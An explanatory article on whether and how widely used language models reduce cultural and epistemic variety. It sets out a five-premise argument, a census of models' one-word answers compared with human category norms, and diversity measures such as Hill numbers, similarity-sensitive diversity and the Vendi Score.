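# Measuring Cultural and Epistemic Homogenization Caused by Widely Used Language Models

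## What it means to say that language models make culture more uniform

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of what a population writes, thinks or believes, either over time or because of a particular cause. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have suspected that large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, are causing such a fall. More than a billion people now get help from a few of these models with emails, essays, research and decisions. If that help pushes all of them the same way, their writing and opinions may become more alike. This is hard to test because variety has many definitions and nobody observes a whole population.

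### How a model produces an answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. (More precisely, it uses tokens, which are words or parts of words.) In an example from *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for" and the model gives "all" a probability of 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. To write, the computer draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. This procedure, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers. With these probabilities, two runs would add the same next word about one time in three. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less random.

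The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers whenever it mispredicts the next word. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't been trained as an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually by supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference optimization on pairs of answers (one chosen, one rejected), then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can score the result. These later stages use far less data. For a small reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports 6 trillion tokens of pretraining text, about 2.3 million example answers, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Two older models supplied all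 the example answers, which suggests one way models might come to resemble each other.

Researchers also need a way to tell whether two answers are alike, and most use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a word or a longer text, so that items with similar meanings lie close together. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, "sweet" lies near "honey" and "candy" and further from "fried". The distances between the embeddings of a thousand answers to one question give a rough idea of how much the answers vary.

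### A change in a population

Homogeneity is a property of a group of texts, so it can't be seen in a single essay. If a thousand students use a language model, each may hand in a better essay than they would have written alone, while the thousand essays together cover a narrower range of ideas. A teacher who reads only one of them will notice only the improvement.

Calling culture "more uniform" also requires a comparison. A thousand answers to "Write a metaphor about time" will resemble one another whoever writes them, since they are all short sentences about time. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that a similarity score means little without a baseline, which is the score to expect without the effect under study. Researchers must also decide what to measure, because a set of texts can have a broad vocabulary and convey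 essentially the same meaning, as Rios-Sialer (2026) points out in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*.

Cultural homogenization concerns style, norms and references. The USC Dornsife news article *AI is changing more than your writing*, about a paper led by the psychologist Yalda Daryani, describes users who ask questions in languages other than English and still get examples based on American holidays and English-language films. If enough people adopt such examples, local references fall out of use.

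Epistemic homogenization concerns claims, beliefs and ways of reasoning. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, study it through climate policy, where the public may stop considering other remedies if assistants keep naming the same few, whatever style people use to discuss them. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) links this worry to "knowledge collapse", Peterson's term for the gradual narrowing of knowledge to fewer and fewer ideas. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, give an example of how reasoning varies. Menominee children in North America often group animals by shared habitat, while European-American children tend to group them by biological category.

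A group can have cultural variety without epistemic variety, and vice versa. Physicists write papers in nearly identical prose but disagree about the claims in them, while a crowd can spread one rumour in many different wordings. We can therefore learn rather little about what people believe by studying their style.

### Ideas easily confused with it

**Mode collapse** is repetition within one model's output. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, had 16 models write 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects. One OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 20B, used the word "quiet" in 66% of its poems. Even the least inventive model rhymed 3,794 distinct words, but a small set of words dominated. This repetition may cause cultural homogenization, but it isn't an instance of it, because if nobody reads or borrows from the poems, nobody's writing changes. Models also repeat different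 words. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in between 26% and 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%, so poets who relied on different models would not all drift towards the same word. The term is used loosely, as Rios-Sialer complains. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) says a model has collapsed when its answers are more alike than those of the people it is meant to represent.

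**Model collapse** is damage to the models themselves that can occur when developers train new models on the output of older ones. A simple example starts by fitting a bell curve to some data, then repeatedly draws a sample from the latest curve and fits a new curve to it, until the curve is far from the original data. *Position* (2025) critiques how researchers use the term and finds definitions that contradict one another. In the definition closest to our subject, a model loses rare cases first. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that such damage is not inevitable. According to some of the theory that *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reviews, model collapse may contribute to a later narrowing of human knowledge, but people could also grow more alike without any retraining.

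**Algorithmic monoculture** occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a uniform crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without a comparable shock. In its model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the applicants by its own judgment or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every firm that uses it. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available on its list. Suppose the vendor ranks the applicants A, C, B, although B is better than C. If both firms use this ranking, the first to hire gets A and the second gets C. If the second firm used its own judgment instead, it might hire B.

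Kleinberg and Raghavan turn this into a theorem with two conditions. One is that when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, the first applicant on either list is better, on average, than the second on the same list. The other is that the firm hiring second does better when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, there is always some vendor accuracy, higher than the firms' own, at which using the vendor is each firm's best choice whatever its rival does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it. The proof starts from the accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the vendor does equally well using the vendor or its own judgment. If the firm uses its own judgment, it would do better still if its rival did too, because the rival would then leave better applicants behind. Both firms would therefore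 do better if neither used the vendor than if both did. This remains true at a slightly higher accuracy, where using the vendor is strictly better for each firm.

The theorem proves that a loss is possible but does not establish how large it is. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a hiring market with shared advice and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare.

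**Outcome homogenization** describes a harm to applicants rather than to firms, in which the same person is rejected everywhere. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system rejects by the share expected if the rejections were independent. If two firms each reject half of all applicants independently, a quarter of applicants are rejected by both. If the firms use the same screening program on the same résumés, half are rejected by both, and the ratio is 2. They also widen "monoculture" to cover systems that only share components. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably raised the ratio. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results that depended on the method of adaptation. Decisions about people can become more uniform in this way while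 what those people write and believe stays as varied as before.

**Bias** is a shift in the average. According to Daryani and her co-authors, models favour individual freedom and fairness over tradition, authority and community. If everybody who used such a model moved two points towards individual freedom on a ten-point scale, the average would change but the spread would not, so this would be bias without homogenization. The two often occur together. When Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse, the nurse was by default a woman in a heterosexual relationship, which is both a biased default and a narrow one.

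### The argument in five premises

The fullest statement of the case for concern is the one by Sourati and colleagues, computer scientists and psychologists at the University of Southern California. It is an opinion paper, which appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* on March 11, 2026, as Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, reports. It draws together existing studies, some by the same researchers, and does not lay out its reasoning in numbered steps, but the reasoning needs five:

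1. Models' answers vary less than people's.
2. People take over what models suggest.
3. Many people use the same or similar models, so the effects add up.
4. New variety does not make up for the loss.
5. The variety lost was worth having.

Premises 1 to 4 yield the conclusion that variety falls. Only with premise 5 does it follow that anyone should mind.

*Models' answers vary less than people's.* Sourati and colleagues cite work in which researchers ran GPT-3.5 a thousand times on questions about values and morals, and got much less variation than people from different cultures show. They attribute this to training, which they say favours frequent patterns and smooths over rare ones. That explanation is incomplete, because a model that had learned the true probabilities and sampled from them would give rare answers exactly as often as people do. Skobelev and colleagues prove a version of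 this point, that the difference in variety shrinks to zero as a model's probabilities approach those of the human population. Real models can be either less varied than people or more varied. With only their initial training, three of the four models they tested gave matching answers to survey questions 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as human respondents did. On programming problems, the corresponding ratio for similarity of program structure ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, where a ratio below 1 means more variety than the human programmers showed. If models usually showed more variety than people answering the same prompts, the argument that they make culture more uniform would fail at this step. Many studies never collect the human answers needed to check this, an omission that Schaeffer and colleagues criticize in one prominent case.

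*People adopt what models suggest.* In an experiment that Sourati and colleagues cite, participants wrote about social media with a model set up to praise or disparage it. Both their texts and their answers to a later attitude survey leaned toward the model's position. Other work finds that users often accept a suggested continuation that seems good enough instead of writing their own. These findings are good evidence that models influence people but weaker evidence that they reduce variety, because a push that moves everyone equally leaves people as different from one another as before. For variety to fall, people who start far from the model's position have to move further toward it than people who start close. It would count against the premise if writers randomly assigned to use an assistant produced a collection of texts as varied as that of writers without one, whether because they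 ignored the suggestions or because they reworked them.

*Many people use the same or similar models.* Of the five, this looks the safest, at least in terms of numbers. OpenAI said in July 2026 that it had more than a billion active users, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By November, the company's head of consumer products put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Yet the market has become less concentrated. The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping* reports that ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI chatbots fell from 75.7% to 61.7% in the year to February 2026, while that of Google's Gemini rose from 5.7% to 24.4%. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* describes the same trend in July. Whether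 dividing the public among rival models keeps it varied depends on whether those models differ as people do or give the same answers. Peter and colleagues fear that personalization will shut each user in an even narrower echo chamber, but a society of many different echo chambers could still contain plenty of variety.

*New variety does not make up for the loss.* The published review says little about this premise. In the preprint, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) wrote that even small, insular groups generate variation from their members' lives, and that globally shared systems risk preventing that variation from emerging. This passage is a conjecture without supporting data, and the published review omits it. Language models may also add variety. Jurafsky and Martin credit them with helping enormous numbers of non-native speakers write better English, and some of those people may now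 publish work they would not otherwise have written. Other people may deliberately avoid sounding like a chatbot. Refuting the premise would require measuring everything a population produces, including work by newcomers, and finding that the total variety had held steady or grown even though each assisted writer had become more conventional.

*The variety lost was worth having.* Sourati and colleagues support this premise by citing John Stuart Mill, who thought that wisdom comes from hearing people of every variety of opinion, and research in which groups of people who reason differently outperform groups of the most able individuals. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalize the idea in a hiring model where the independence of two judgments can be worth more than the accuracy of one. But Sourati and colleagues grant that too much variety makes coordination and communication harder, and that a standard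 language can protect speakers of nonstandard dialects from prejudice. Peter and colleagues add that post-training should remove toxic and false answers. The premise would fail in any domain where the missing answers were mostly mistakes, or where groups solved problems just as well without them. The same loss can also do both harm and good. When an assistant polishes a person's prose, it can erase the dropped words and simplified grammar that are early signs of Alzheimer's disease, but it also makes it harder for anyone to profile the writer.

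## Counting the effective number of different answers

To check whether models' answers vary less than people's, researchers need a unit of variety. Many ecologists eventually chose the effective number of species to measure variety in forests and reefs. The same unit works for answers, except that we count kinds instead of species. A kind can be a word, an idea, a factual claim, an opinion or a style.

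### Richness and evenness

In two hypothetical groups, each with a hundred people, everyone names a tree. In the oak group, 95 people say oak, 3 say maple, 1 says pine and 1 says willow. In the mixed group, people name eight different trees, with 31, 20, 15, 12, 10, 6, 4 and 2 people naming each.

Richness is the number of kinds of answer, which is four for the oak group and eight for the mixed group. By this count the mixed group is only twice as varied, which seems too little, since nearly everyone in the oak group answers "oak". Richness doesn't measure evenness, which is how equally the answers are divided among the kinds.

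Richness is also hard to measure. In *What do we mean by diversity?* (2019), the ecologist Lou Jost describes a team that collected butterflies at one site in the Amazon for ten years and was still finding new species at the end. Similarly, if we asked ten thousand people to name a tree, somebody would say baobab, so the count depends on how many people we ask. The review *Ecological Diversity* (2018) reports that ecologists have no agreed way to measure evenness by itself. Most of their indices combine it with richness.

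### The Hill numbers

Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and diversity*, derives the effective number from rarity. An answer with a share p of the total has a rarity of 1/p. In the oak group, oak has a rarity of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and willow has a rarity of 100. A population is diverse if its answers are rare on average, so we can measure diversity by averaging the rarities, with each kind weighted by its share. For the oak group, this gives 0.95 × 1/0.95 + 0.03 × 1/0.03 + 0.01 × 1/0.01 + 0.01 × 1/0.01 = 4. Each kind contributes exactly 1, with the single willow adding as much as all 95 oaks, so the ordinary average of the rarities is just the richness.

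Other sorts of average give less influence to a few enormous values. To compute one, raise each rarity to the power 1 − q, take the weighted average, and then raise the result to the power 1/(1 − q). Since p × (1/p)^(1 − q) equals p^q, the formula simplifies to

D(q) = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + pₙ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

This is the Hill number of order q, named after Mark Hill, the ecologist who introduced these measures in 1973. A larger q gives more weight to common kinds and less to rare ones.

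If all n kinds are equally common, each share is 1/n, the sum in the brackets is n^(1 − q), and D(q) equals n for every q. This makes D(q) an effective number, so a value of 6.2 means the population is slightly more diverse than one with six equally common answers.

At q = 1 the formula would have us divide by zero, but it approaches a definite value as q approaches 1. Its logarithm is

ln D(q) = ln(p₁^q + … + pₙ^q) / (1 − q)

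At q = 1 the shares add up to 1, so the numerator and denominator are both zero. L'Hôpital's rule lets us replace each with its derivative with respect to q, which at q = 1 is p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ for the numerator and −1 for the denominator. The limit is therefore the Shannon entropy, H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ), which measures how uncertain we are about the kind of a randomly chosen item. So D(1) = e^H. An earlier paper also titled *Entropy and diversity* (Jost, 2006) singles out order 1 because it weights every kind exactly by its share, without favouring rare or common kinds.

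At order q = 2, the formula becomes 1/(p₁² + … + pₙ²), where the sum of squares is the probability that two answers drawn at random with replacement are of the same kind. As q goes to infinity, the Hill number approaches 1 divided by the share of the most common kind.

| Order q | Meaning | Oak group | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | number of kinds | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | exponential of Shannon entropy | 1.28 | 6.2 |
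| 2 | 1 ÷ probability that two answers match | 1.11 | 5.3 |
| infinity | 1 ÷ share of the most common answer | 1.05 | 3.2 |

At orders 1 and 2, the mixed group is almost five times as diverse as the oak group, which fits the impression a person would get from talking to both groups.

### Why ecologists settled on effective numbers

For decades ecologists used richness, Shannon entropy and the Gini-Simpson index (the probability that two random individuals belong to different species), often all in one article, while others kept proposing new indices. By 1971 the confusion was so bad that Hurlbert called species diversity a "nonconcept" (quoted in *Ecological Diversity*).

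Much of the trouble came from ecologists reporting the percentage change in an index after a fire or a drought, whichever index they had used. This works for richness but not for the other two. In a community of a hundred equally common species, two random individuals belong to the same species one time in a hundred, so the Gini-Simpson index is 0.99. If half the species die out, the index falls to 0.98, which looks like a loss of 1%. The effective number for a Gini-Simpson value x is 1/(1 − x), which is 100 before the extinction and 50 after it. The index can't rise above 1, so all very diverse communities have values just below 1, and Jost notes that even the extinction of 90% of the species might lower the index by less than 1%.

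Shannon entropy has a milder form of the same defect. In an example that Leinster adapts from Jost, a plague kills off 90% of a continent's million equally common species, and the entropy falls by 17%. It falls by more, 21%, when a community of four equally common species loses one. In another example, an oil company plans to destroy all wildlife on half of a group of 16 equal islands that have no species in common. Each island has an effective number of 4, so the total is 64 before the work and 32 after it. The logarithm of 32 is 83% of the logarithm of 64, so the company's lawyers could say that 83% of the diversity will survive, and the environmentalists' lawyers could say that 83% will be lost, because the islands to be destroyed also have an effective number of 32.

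Hill numbers give the sensible answer, a loss of half, because they have what ecologists call the doubling property. Suppose we split every kind into two equal parts and count each part as a separate kind. Each share p becomes two shares of p/2, so the sum in the formula grows by a factor of 2 × (1/2)^q, or 2^(1 − q). Raising this factor to the power 1/(1 − q) gives 2, so the Hill number doubles at every order, however uneven the shares were. It also doubles if we pool two equally large, equally diverse populations that have no kinds in common. Percentages and ratios of Hill numbers therefore mean what people expect.

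Leinster also proves that the Hill numbers are the only measures of diversity with certain natural properties. Chao, Chiu and Hsieh (2012), in *Proposing a resolution to debates on diversity partitioning*, report that participants in a forum in the journal *Ecology* reached a consensus in favour of the Hill numbers. According to *A conceptual guide to measuring species diversity*, the traditional indices are still widely used despite decades of valid criticism.

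Research on language technology is further behind. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) examined 188 papers that quantify diversity and found about 80 different measures with more than 100 names. Authors rarely explained their choice of measure. Estève and colleagues compare this to the earlier proliferation of indices in ecology.

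Ricotta and Feoli (2024), in *Hill numbers everywhere. Does it make ecological sense?*, object that a scale on which every additional species counts the same is wrong for many questions. For the stability of an ecosystem, a sixth species may matter much more than a 501st. The same applies to ideas, since someone planning a party probably gains more from a third suggestion than from a thirtieth. But at a given order, converting an index to an effective number never changes which of two populations ranks as more diverse. The objection therefore affects judgments of how bad a loss of variety is, but not whether one occurred.

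### When the order changes the verdict

The choice of q, unlike the choice of scale, can reverse a ranking. Suppose a hundred people divide evenly among five remedies for insomnia. Then they start consulting an assistant. Sixty adopt the remedy it suggests, and the other forty each come up with one that nobody else uses. Whether the group has become more uniform depends on q.

Its diversity has risen from 5 to 41 at order 0 and from 5 to 8.6 at order 1, but has fallen from 5 to 2.7 at order 2 and to 1.7 at order infinity. The change switches from a rise to a fall at an order of about 1.3. The rise at low orders is reassuring if the concern is that unusual remedies will vanish, but the fall at high orders is worrying if the concern is that a single remedy will crowd out the rest.

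Such reversals are common in real data. Using published figures for marine organisms at 16 sites off Norway, Leinster found that for at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites, which site is more diverse depends on the order. This lets researchers pick, knowingly or not, the order that supports the conclusion they wanted. Leinster's remedy is to plot the Hill number against q, a curve called the diversity profile. For the great apes, the profile drops from 8 at order 0 to barely above 1 at almost every other order, because there are eight species but 99.99% of the individuals are human. If one population's profile lies above another's everywhere, the first population is more diverse at every order. If the profiles cross, researchers who claim that variety fell need to say which order matters and why.

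### Naming a tree 840 times

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) ran something close to the imaginary tree survey on language models. He gave 105 models from more than twenty developers 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered each prompt up to eight times, in separate conversations, which produced 78,348 usable answers. Parikh merged plurals and spelling variants and otherwise treated two answers as the same kind only if the words matched exactly. This avoids embeddings and the dispute over how similar two texts must be to count as alike, but it also means that a pine counts as being as different from a fir as from a palm.

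In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. Oak accounted for 95% of the answers for trees, hammer for 95% of tools, and rose for 92% of flowers. In the median category, the top answer's share was 58%. A few categories had no clear favourite, such as virtues, where the most common answer was honesty at 23%.

In one prompt, models were asked to pick any word. They chose "serendipity" in 372 of 816 answers (46%), and "apple" came next with 44. The answers included 122 different words, so the order-0 diversity, or richness, is 122. Parikh's counts give a much lower effective number at higher orders, about 4.6 at order 2 and 2.2 at order infinity. Richness alone could therefore make the models seem more inventive than they are.

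Word frequency only partly explains the models' top answers. Sourati and colleagues say that training favours frequent patterns, and within a category the more common words did tend to get more answers. But in only 14 of the 96 categories was the top answer also the word most common in written text among those the models gave. "Potato" is more common in text than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetable answers, and "serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words. A program that drew from the models' answers in proportion to word frequency would pick the top answer 12% of the time on average, while the models gave it 63% of the time.

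This rules out word frequency as the main explanation, but a model could instead have learned how often people mention a word *as an example of its category*. Writers may use "potato" more often overall but choose "carrot" when they need an example of a typical vegetable, and a count of words across all kinds of text wouldn't show that.

When models didn't give the most common answer, they usually gave the same alternative. Of the inventors other than Edison, 95% were Tesla, and of the condiments other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. Asking for originality increased variety a little. In an earlier round with 44 models, asking for an unusual fruit instead of just a fruit tripled richness from 4 different fruits to 12, but durian and rambutan together made up 78% of the answers.

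### Which models conform, and whether newer ones conform more

To compare individual models, Parikh scores each one by the average surprisal of all its answers. For each answer, he takes its share of all the *other* models' answers to the same prompt and computes −log₂ of that share, which is the base-2 logarithm of the rarity used to build the Hill numbers. Each additional bit means that the answer is half as common among other models. Parikh adds 1 to every count so that an answer no other model gave doesn't get an infinite score. For instance, if the other models gave 832 answers of 10 different kinds, an answer that appears 790 times among them scores 0.09 bits, and one that never appears scores about 9.7.

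Scores ran from 1.00 bits for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Some models scored high because their answers were scattered, but a model can also score high by repeating an unusual answer. Claude Fable 5 got part of its 1.76 by naming gouda as its cheese all eight times, where most models say cheddar. Among 25 models that let the user switch off step-by-step reasoning, the average score was 1.54 with their usual settings and 2.10 with reasoning off, so some of the conformity comes from how companies run their models.

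The census is good evidence that today's models give similar answers, but only weak evidence that each generation gives more similar answers than the last. Across 58 models from six major providers, surprisal fell with release order, with a modest correlation of −0.27. But each provider's releases mix small, fast models with large ones, and when Parikh compared only models of similar size, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which is indistinguishable from chance. The trend also varied by provider. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Alibaba's Qwen became more conventional. Claude did too, up to Opus 4.5 and its immediate successors, after which several releases moved away from the consensus (Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98) and others stayed near it. DeepSeek's score doubled from 1.61 to 3.23 between two versions developed from the same base model, then dropped again.

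Parikh counts every model equally, although a few of them have nearly all the users. Weighting models by their number of users would probably show more uniform answers. "Serendipity" was 49% of the answers from the 87 models of major developers, but only 28% of those from the other 18, which were mostly small or customized for particular personas.

### The comparison with people

People also tend to say "oak", so showing that models are less varied than people requires a human baseline. Parikh used category norms from 2004, which psychologists compiled by asking people to list members of a category. The norms cover 20 of his categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them. On average, the top answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. For trees, oak made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of the people's, the same top shares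 as in the imaginary groups above. The models rarely gave some answers that were common among people. For example, 14% of people named orange first when listing fruits, but it was only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

These figures pool repeated answers from each model, while every person answered once. To make the comparison fairer, Parikh gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories where he had the complete human distribution. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. He doesn't give the order q, which matters because the effective number for the mixed group above ranges from 8 to 3.2 depending on q. Still, the top answer took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's, so the gap is also wide at order infinity.

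The people listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used the first item on each list, whereas the models were asked for only one word. People starting a long list may begin with an obvious example, while they might try to be original if they could name only one. If so, the list task made people's answers look more alike than the models' prompt would have, and the true gap between people and models is larger than Parikh found. The difference in tasks could also have had the opposite effect, and only an experiment that gives people and models the same instructions would show which is right.

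The people were American undergraduates, a narrow sample by age, education and nationality. Asked to name a country, 66% of them named the United States. The models named it only twice in 820 answers and spread their choices over Japan, France, Canada and others. This was one of two exceptions to the general pattern, and here the people were far more uniform than the models (the other exception, occupations, was nearly a tie). The sample explains the result, because students from fifty countries would have named many more countries. A broader group would probably have given more varied trees and vegetables too. If so, the students understate human variety, and the gap between models and people worldwide is wider than 2.2 against 8.9. One advantage of using norms from 2004 is that chatbots could not have influenced the answers.

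Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of population. When prompted for a gemstone, models produced "diamond" 30% of the time and "sapphire" 27%. When prompted for "a precious stone", the phrase in the human norms, they produced "diamond" 88% of the time. The concentration in any one category therefore depends partly on the prompt. This doesn't undermine Parikh's comparison with people, because he used the psychologists' phrases to rerun the six categories whose wording differed.

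Asking for a single word might also have forced models to give clichéd answers, so Parikh dropped that requirement and recorded the first answer in each free reply. Oak still led with 95%, but Vincent van Gogh replaced Picasso among painters, presumably because the one-word limit favours people known by a single name. The ranking of models changed more, with a correlation of 0.58 between the two versions, so the census is more reliable about models as a group than about any one of them. It covers only English questions with one-word answers. A model that always says "oak" might still write varied essays about trees, and exact matching could not measure that variety because hardly any two essays are identical.

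## Measuring variety when answers partly overlap

Parikh could count kinds because every answer was a single word. If a thousand students write essays about trees, each essay is its own kind and the Hill number is 1,000 at every order, even if 999 of the students lightly reworded the same essay. Researchers could sort the essays into kinds by hand or with a clustering program, but the result would depend on how much they let two essays differ and still count as the same kind. A common alternative is to give every pair of texts a similarity score.

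### Partial resemblance

Ecologists had the same problem. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, complain that the usual indices rate six species of barnacle as no less diverse than six dramatically different species. Their remedy starts with a similarity Zᵢⱼ for each pair of kinds, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. They then replace a kind's share of the population with its "ordinariness", the average similarity between that kind and a randomly chosen item:

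(Zp)ᵢ = Zᵢ₁p₁ + Zᵢ₂p₂ + … + Zᵢₙpₙ

A rare kind can still be ordinary if it resembles a common one. The Hill numbers average the rarities 1/p, and Leinster and Cobbold average 1/(Zp) in the same way, which gives

D(q) = (p₁(Zp)₁^(q − 1) + … + pₙ(Zp)ₙ^(q − 1))^(1/(1 − q))

If different kinds have nothing in common, (Zp)ᵢ equals pᵢ and D(q) is the ordinary Hill number. Any similarity between kinds lowers D(q), so Hill numbers overstate the variety of a population whose kinds overlap.

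Suppose three people complete the sentence "Time is a …" with "river", "stream" and "thief". River and stream have a similarity of 0.9, and thief has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The ordinariness of river is (1 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3, or 0.67. Stream has the same value, and thief has (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or 0.40. The diversity at order 2 is 1 divided by the average ordinariness (0.578), so the three answers count as 1.73 different metaphors, compared with 3 if similarity is ignored.

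This approach also makes the result depend less on how items are classified. Leinster and Cobbold describe a hypothetical community of three species with shares of 10%, 30% and 60%. A taxonomist then reclassifies the largest as two equally common species. The Hill number of order infinity doubles from 1.67 to 3.33, although the animals are the same. If the two new species are given a similarity of 0.9, diversity rises only to 1.75.

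Leinster suggests a way to check a similarity such as 0.9 against intuition. If an even mix of two kinds seems to have an effective number of d, their similarity should be 2/d − 1. A similarity of 0.9 therefore means that river and stream together count as about 1.05 metaphors. Someone who thinks they count as 1.3 should use 0.54. Leinster and Cobbold accept that there is no correct value, because diversity depends on which characteristics matter to the person measuring it.

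The choice of similarity values can reverse a diversity ranking. In data on six butterfly species from a rainforest in Ecuador, the canopy is at least as diverse as the understorey at every order if each species is treated as completely different from the others. When Leinster and Cobbold gave species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5, the understorey became more diverse at orders above about 1, because most of the canopy's butterflies belonged to a single genus. Researchers who compare essays make a similar choice when they pick a model to compute the embeddings.

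### Rao's entropy, mean pairwise cosine and the Vendi Score

At order 2, the average ordinariness is the average similarity of two items drawn at random with replacement. Subtracting it from 1 gives Rao's quadratic entropy, the expected dissimilarity of two items drawn this way. For the three metaphors it is 0.42. When different kinds have nothing in common, Rao's entropy equals the Gini-Simpson index, and it shares that index's defect of barely changing when a very diverse population loses half its variety.

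Mean pairwise cosine is nearly the same quantity. The cosine of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers average it over all pairs of texts, leaving out each text's similarity of 1 to itself. If we treat the similarities of the three metaphors as cosines, the mean is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or 0.37. For n texts with a mean pairwise cosine of m, the order-2 diversity is n/(1 + (n − 1)m), which is close to 1/m when n is large.

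Anyone who reports a mean pairwise cosine has therefore in effect chosen order 2, at which new but rare ideas hardly affect the result. Equal changes in the cosine also don't correspond to equal changes in variety. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 doubles the effective number, while a fall from 0.92 to 0.91 raises it by about 1%.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from the same similarities but combine them differently. They put the similarities of n items in a matrix, divide every entry by n and compute the matrix's eigenvalues. Roughly, the eigenvalues measure how the set's variation is distributed over independent directions. For a suitable similarity function they are never negative and sum to 1, so they can be treated as shares. The Vendi Score is e^H, where H is the Shannon entropy of the eigenvalues. For river, stream and thief, the eigenvalues are 0.641, 0.326 and 0.033,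 and the score is about 2.15.

In *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2024) define a score for every order q by putting the eigenvalues into the formula for the Hill numbers. They prove that when every pair of items is either identical or completely different, the eigenvalues equal each kind's share of the items, so the scores equal the Hill numbers.

The Vendi Score and Leinster and Cobbold's measure give different values when answers are partly similar. If river and stream were identical and thief had nothing in common with them, both measures would give 1.89 at order 1. With the similarities above, Leinster and Cobbold's measure falls to 1.78 and the Vendi Score rises to 2.15. The difference is easiest to explain at order 2, where Leinster and Cobbold's measure is 1 divided by the average similarity and the Vendi Score is 1 divided by the average *squared* similarity. Squaring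 reduces 0.9 only to 0.81 but reduces 0.1 to 0.01, so weak similarities affect the Vendi Score much less than strong ones do.

The Vendi Score can detect clusters of near-duplicates that average similarity doesn't reveal. Compare two sets of four metaphors. The first contains two pairs of exact duplicates, with no similarity between the pairs. In the second, every metaphor has a similarity of 1/3 to every other. The mean pairwise similarity is 1/3 in both sets, and so Leinster and Cobbold's order-2 diversity is 2 in both. The Vendi Score is 2 for the first set and 3.46 for the second. Among the molecule-generating programs that Friedman and Dieng compared, one was among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but had the lowest Vendi Score because it kept producing exact copies.

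Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise also gets a high score, so researchers need a separate measure of quality. The score also can't exceed the number of items, so comparisons are fair only between samples of equal size.

### The same words or the same meaning

The similarity can be in wording or meaning. Lexical measures compare words and take little computation. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams (sequences of n words) in a text divided by the total number. Because writers reuse words, this ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, so a long essay can look less varied than its first paragraph. Two variants, MTLD and MATTR, average the ratio over shorter stretches of the text. Estève and colleagues note that this makes them insensitive to length. To compare whole texts, researchers often use self-BLEU, the average overlap in n-grams between pairs of texts. Friedman and Dieng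 used n-gram overlaps to calculate the Vendi Score and got 4.88 for sets of five captions that different people wrote for the same photograph. Captions from a program that used beam search, which looks for the most probable sentences, scored about 3 for every five captions.

Five captions may use different words but still describe the same dog on the same beach. Semantic measures, which usually rely on embeddings, are meant to detect this similarity in meaning. During a model's training, variety in wording can even rise while variety in meaning falls, or the reverse.

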